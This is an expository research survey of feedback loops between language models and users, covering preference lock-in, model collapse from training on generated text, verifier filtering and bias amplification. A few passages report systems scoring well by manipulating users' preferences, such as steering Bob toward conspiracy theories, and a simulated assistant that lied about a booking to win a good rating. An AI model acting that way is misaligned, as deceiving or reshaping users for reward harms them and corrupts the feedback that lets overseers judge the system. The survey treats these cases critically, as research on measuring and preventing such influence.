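*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that people learn from language models, the models learn from people, and this loop entrenches existing ideas. It looks for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that shared an opening, then measured the diversity of the concepts people used as new versions of the models replaced old ones.

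Unlike the simulations, these conversations involve real people and real models, but the measure is indirect. The paper treats a loss of diversity as an early sign, weaker than lock-in itself. Diversity could also fall because the site's later visitors used it for a narrower range of tasks, or because a new version was better at some of them. The mirror site's conversations may never have reached OpenAI's training data, so the researchers have to assume that its users resemble ChatGPT users in general. Such data can show that people's questions changed along with the models, but proving a feedback loop would require following the same people over time and knowing what the models learned from them.

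### Which changes count as harm

People's preferences also change for good reasons, and some systems exist to change them. A language course fails if it doesn't change its students' tastes and abilities. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. They want to keep a system from gaining by changing people's minds, but they don't want to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

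One approach is to judge a system by what the user wanted at the start. By this standard, the displacement of 0.5 in the taste example is a loss, but so is every acquired taste. The standard can also hold people to their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a patient who currently approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

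Judging by what the user wants at the end has the opposite weakness, because any change that the user comes to like counts as good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see more of them if he came to believe in them. His satisfaction is −100 points the first time he is shown them and +100 each time after that. If the system is scored by adding up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him gives a positive total from the third round on.

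Bob's ratings alone can't establish that it was wrong for the system to change his preferences. If it had recommended piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and he had disliked it at first and later loved it, the ratings would be exactly the same, but the system would be a good teacher. The difference lies in how the system changed him and whether he had reason to trust it, which the ratings don't measure.

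The 2022 paper uses as its standard the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. This allows for some change, but it depends on what the random recommender can offer. It also counts improvements as suspicious if they wouldn't have happened by themselves, a test that a good teacher would fail. The 2024 paper compares eight standards and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much. Its most cautious proposal is to allow only behaviour that every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this would rule out both the conspiracy theories and the piano lessons.

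Some cases are easier because they don't require choosing between a user's earlier and later preferences. The simulated assistant that lied about a booking got a good rating only because the user didn't know the truth. The user would have objected to the lie before the conversation, and would withdraw the rating on arriving at the airport. The same is true when an assistant conceals the risks of smoking. A developer can test for this kind of deception by showing raters what the system really did, or by asking them again once they have seen the consequences.

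Collecting new ratings from Bob doesn't help, because once he believes the conspiracy theories, he will sincerely ask for more of them. A company that retrains on those ratings will conclude that it is giving him what he wants.

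## Language models trained on text from earlier models

When people publish chatbot-written text on the web and developers collect it, the next model trains on both human writing and the output of earlier models. The distribution map D(θ) is then a mixture of text written by people and text generated by model θ.

Retraining a model only on its own output, in unlimited supply, returns the same model, because no other model predicts that output better. Every model is then performatively stable, even one that writes nonsense. With a limited supply, each retraining adds random error that later data don't correct.

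### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each language model is trained on text from the one before. They first trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set, had it write another, and repeated the process.

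The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, along with some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. A model loses the rare parts of the original distribution in the early stage and retains little variety of any kind by the late stage.

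Finite sampling has been proposed as the main reason that language models trained on text from earlier models lose variety. Suppose each round's training set has 1,000 words and the model reproduces their frequencies exactly. A word with a share of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the next set, and once it is missing, no later model can produce it. A word with a share of one in ten is practically certain to appear, though its share drifts up or down. Each word's expected share stays the same from round to round, but a share of zero is permanent, so after enough rounds only one word remains. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original share.

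Models trained on text from earlier models can lose words slowly. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the number of rounds of training before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A name that occurs five times may disappear within a few rounds, while a word that occurs a million times would remain through any realistic number of rounds.

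Sampling error probably wasn't the only cause of collapse in the Wikipedia experiment. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of choosing one at random, so it drops unlikely words no matter how much text they generate. The harsher version of the experiment also used no human text after the first round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable under those conditions, which developers have little reason to create.

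### Mixing in human data and keeping old data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues replied within months to an early version of the collapse result that circulated in 2023. Their paper, *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), studied a developer who keeps the original real data in every round and adds output from the latest model. They proved that retraining converges to the best available model if the first model is close enough to it and the share of real data is large enough. For a type of model that can match the real data perfectly, the guarantee allows up to one generated example for every two real ones. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one instead of reaching it.

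The same real data can be reused in each round, so this remedy doesn't require new human work. Bertrand and colleagues tested it on image generators. Training on generated images alone ruined the output in every case. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures, a strong generator remained stable even with as many generated images as real ones. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it remained stable with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

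In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the set-up of earlier experiments, which mostly replaced old data with new, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model was trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus all the generated ones so far.

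The error on the original kind of story rose in every configuration when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't explain the difference. The error also rose faster when the generated text favoured likely words more strongly, which fits the suspicion about beam search. Accumulating data worked less well for a face-image generator, whose error rose slowly and whose faces lost details such as glasses.

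A model that is just an average shows why old data help. Suppose each round's data have the current model's mean plus a chance error eᵢ with variance v. If the developer keeps only the latest data, the errors add up, and after n rounds the variance is nv. If the developer keeps everything, round i supplies only one part in i of the pool, so it moves the average by eᵢ/i. The total variance is then

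v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100v and accumulation 1.63v. The same two formulas hold for linear regression, where v also depends on the number of features. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved the one for replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the one for accumulation. The bound limits further damage, but the model never recovers from the errors it already has.

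### How quickly human text corrects a model

Recovery requires new human text, and Hardt calculates how fast it works. Let P* be the distribution of human text, meaning the probability of each next word in each context, and let Pₜ be the model's distribution after t rounds. If a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the latest model, an exact refit gives

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Subtracting P* from both sides leaves

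Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

so the distance from human text shrinks by the factor λ each round. This is the stable-signal theory again, with human text as the signal. Suppose people use a certain word 10 times per million words and the first model uses it 40 times. With λ = 0.9, about 35 percent of the gap remains after ten rounds, and the model uses the word about 20 times per million.

The human share may even shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If λₜ is the generated fraction in round t, the fraction of the original gap that remains is the product of all the λₜ so far. When every λₜ is above zero, this product tends to zero exactly when the human fractions 1 − λₜ add up to infinity. Human fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and 1/(t + 1) of the gap remains after t rounds. Fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't meet it, and the gap shrinks only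 toward half its original size.

Keeping all past data makes the correction much slower. Suppose each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text to a pool that has size Nₜ₊₁ afterwards. Before the additions, the pool has the distribution Pₜ, since the current model is an exact fit to it. Adding generated text therefore changes nothing, and only the new human text moves the pool:

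Pₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − r/Nₜ₊₁)(Pₜ − P*)

The pool grows in proportion to t, so each round corrects a fraction of about r/((r + g)t) of the remaining gap. These fractions add up to about r/(r + g) times the logarithm of t, and the gap shrinks like

t^(−r/(r+g))

With a human share of 10 percent, the exponent is −0.1, so each further tenfold reduction takes ten billion times as many rounds. The table assumes that share and a starting pool as large as one round's additions:

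| Rounds | Gap left, latest model's text and new human text only | Gap left, all past data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |

Keeping old data in the training pool protects a model against new chance errors but also preserves its old mistakes. A developer should therefore keep the old data if the pool began with representative human text, since there is little to correct, but would do better to discard some of it if the pool began with a distorted sample.

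Hardt's formulas leave out sampling error, which caused the collapse. Without it, a model trained only on its own output would never change. We can add the error back for the simple average. If a fixed fraction of each round's data is new human text, the variance levels off at v/(1 − λ²), where v is the variance that sampling adds each round and λ is the model-generated share. For λ = 0.9, this is about 5.3v. Ten percent human text therefore prevents unlimited drift, though a rare word may still disappear until it occurs in new human text.

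A developer also has to know λ, but it is hard to tell generated text from human text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) adds that developers unintentionally train on the output of one another's models, so a company that removed only its own model's text would underestimate the generated share.

### Filtering generated text

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it. They may have a stronger model grade the text, ask people to judge it, or run automatic tests on code. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) analyses a verifier that only accepts or rejects each example. In the paper's main theory, the verifier has an estimate of the right answer and rejects examples too far from it.

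Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's best guess is 11, and the first model's estimate is 8. The model generates values around 8, and the verifier rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, so the next model's estimate is higher. Repeated rounds first improve the estimate by raising it to 10, then make it worse by moving it towards 11. Yi and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, retraining generally converges to the verifier's best guess, and that a stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not the final value.

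In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With a verifier, the digits became sharper and ended up looking comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without a verifier, they degraded badly. The improvement comes from information the verifier supplies, so retraining can't keep improving the model beyond the limits of that information.

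The limit matters less where a program can check an answer exactly, as with many coding problems. But checking correctness doesn't preserve variety. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theory in which selecting the highest-scoring output eventually leaves only the kinds that score highest. Using user ratings to choose text for the next training set can have the same effect.

### Biases that grow through generated labels

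*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines when a model exaggerates a bias in its data and whether retraining makes it worse. Suppose a data set contains pictures of women in hospital uniform, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses. If people post its labels online and the developer collects them, more than two thirds of the women in the next training set will be labeled as nurses. A model that instead labels a random two thirds as nurses leaves the proportion unchanged.

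Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the biases of their training data to within some error δ. Suppose each round adds m human labels and k model labels to the data. If the data have come to exaggerate the human bias by B, the model's labels exaggerate it by at most B + δ. In the long run, the data's exaggeration is at most the model's share of the labels times the model's exaggeration. In the worst case

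B = (k/(m + k)) × (B + δ)

which gives B = kδ/m. The model's own exaggeration, B + δ, is therefore never more than

((m + k)/m) × δ

If models supply 80 percent of new labels, the loop can multiply the original error by at most five.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. One used a collection of small images, half of them dogs, and took 80 percent of new labels from the model. Over 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy meanwhile improved because the data set was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the shift.

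A second task had a much larger initial error. In picture categories where about 70 percent of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90 percent of the time, before any feedback. After 16 rounds the figure was 97 percent, so most of the exaggeration came from the first training run.

Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences for 13 rounds, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The increase depended on how the model chose its words. When it picked at random from the likelier words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per completion. With beam search, which looks for the most likely sequence of words, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Calibration keeps a bias from growing, but even a perfectly calibrated model repeats any bias in the human labels.

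### When people talk like the models

All of these remedies rely on a source that the model doesn't influence. Hardt's formulas assume that P* stays fixed, and researchers have begun to test whether human language does stay fixed. Written text is poor evidence because a word that chatbots favour may appear only because a chatbot wrote the sentence, as *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) points out. Wei and colleagues cite findings that AI assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing and makes their work more alike, but these findings don't show how those people would write unaided.

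Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech in 737,083 hours of podcasts. They compared words that ChatGPT overuses with a combination of other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above the level predicted by the comparison words 13 to 18 months after the release. The share was a little over 30 percent above the predicted level in education and business podcasts, and did not rise in sports podcasts.

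Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. "Delve" later fell below its expected level, after the press and social media had made it known as a sign of AI writing and newer models had begun to use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

An experiment with 496 people supports a causal link between a chatbot's word choices and people's later speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

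The experiment covers minutes rather than years, and the podcasts include only English-speaking hosts and guests who chose to broadcast. A change in vocabulary is also weak evidence about whether people adopt a model's facts or opinions. But Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training.

The effect of people imitating models depends on whether something also draws them back to their earlier usage. The decline of "delve" suggests that people sometimes resist a word once they associate it with machines. Suppose again that λ = 0.9, and that human text in each round moves a fifth of the way from its old pattern toward the model's. The share of the data that is independent of the model falls from 10 percent to 8, so 43 percent of the initial gap between the model and the old human distribution remains after ten rounds, instead of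 35. The model still approaches that distribution, but more slowly.

The outcome is worse if people adopt what they hear. Suppose that their use of a word moves 5 percent of the way towards the model's each round and nothing moves it back, while the model still trains on 10 percent human text. If people start at 10 uses per million words and the model at 40, both settle at 20. New human text then contains the word as often as the model's output does, so only recordings from before the first model would show that people used to say it half as often.
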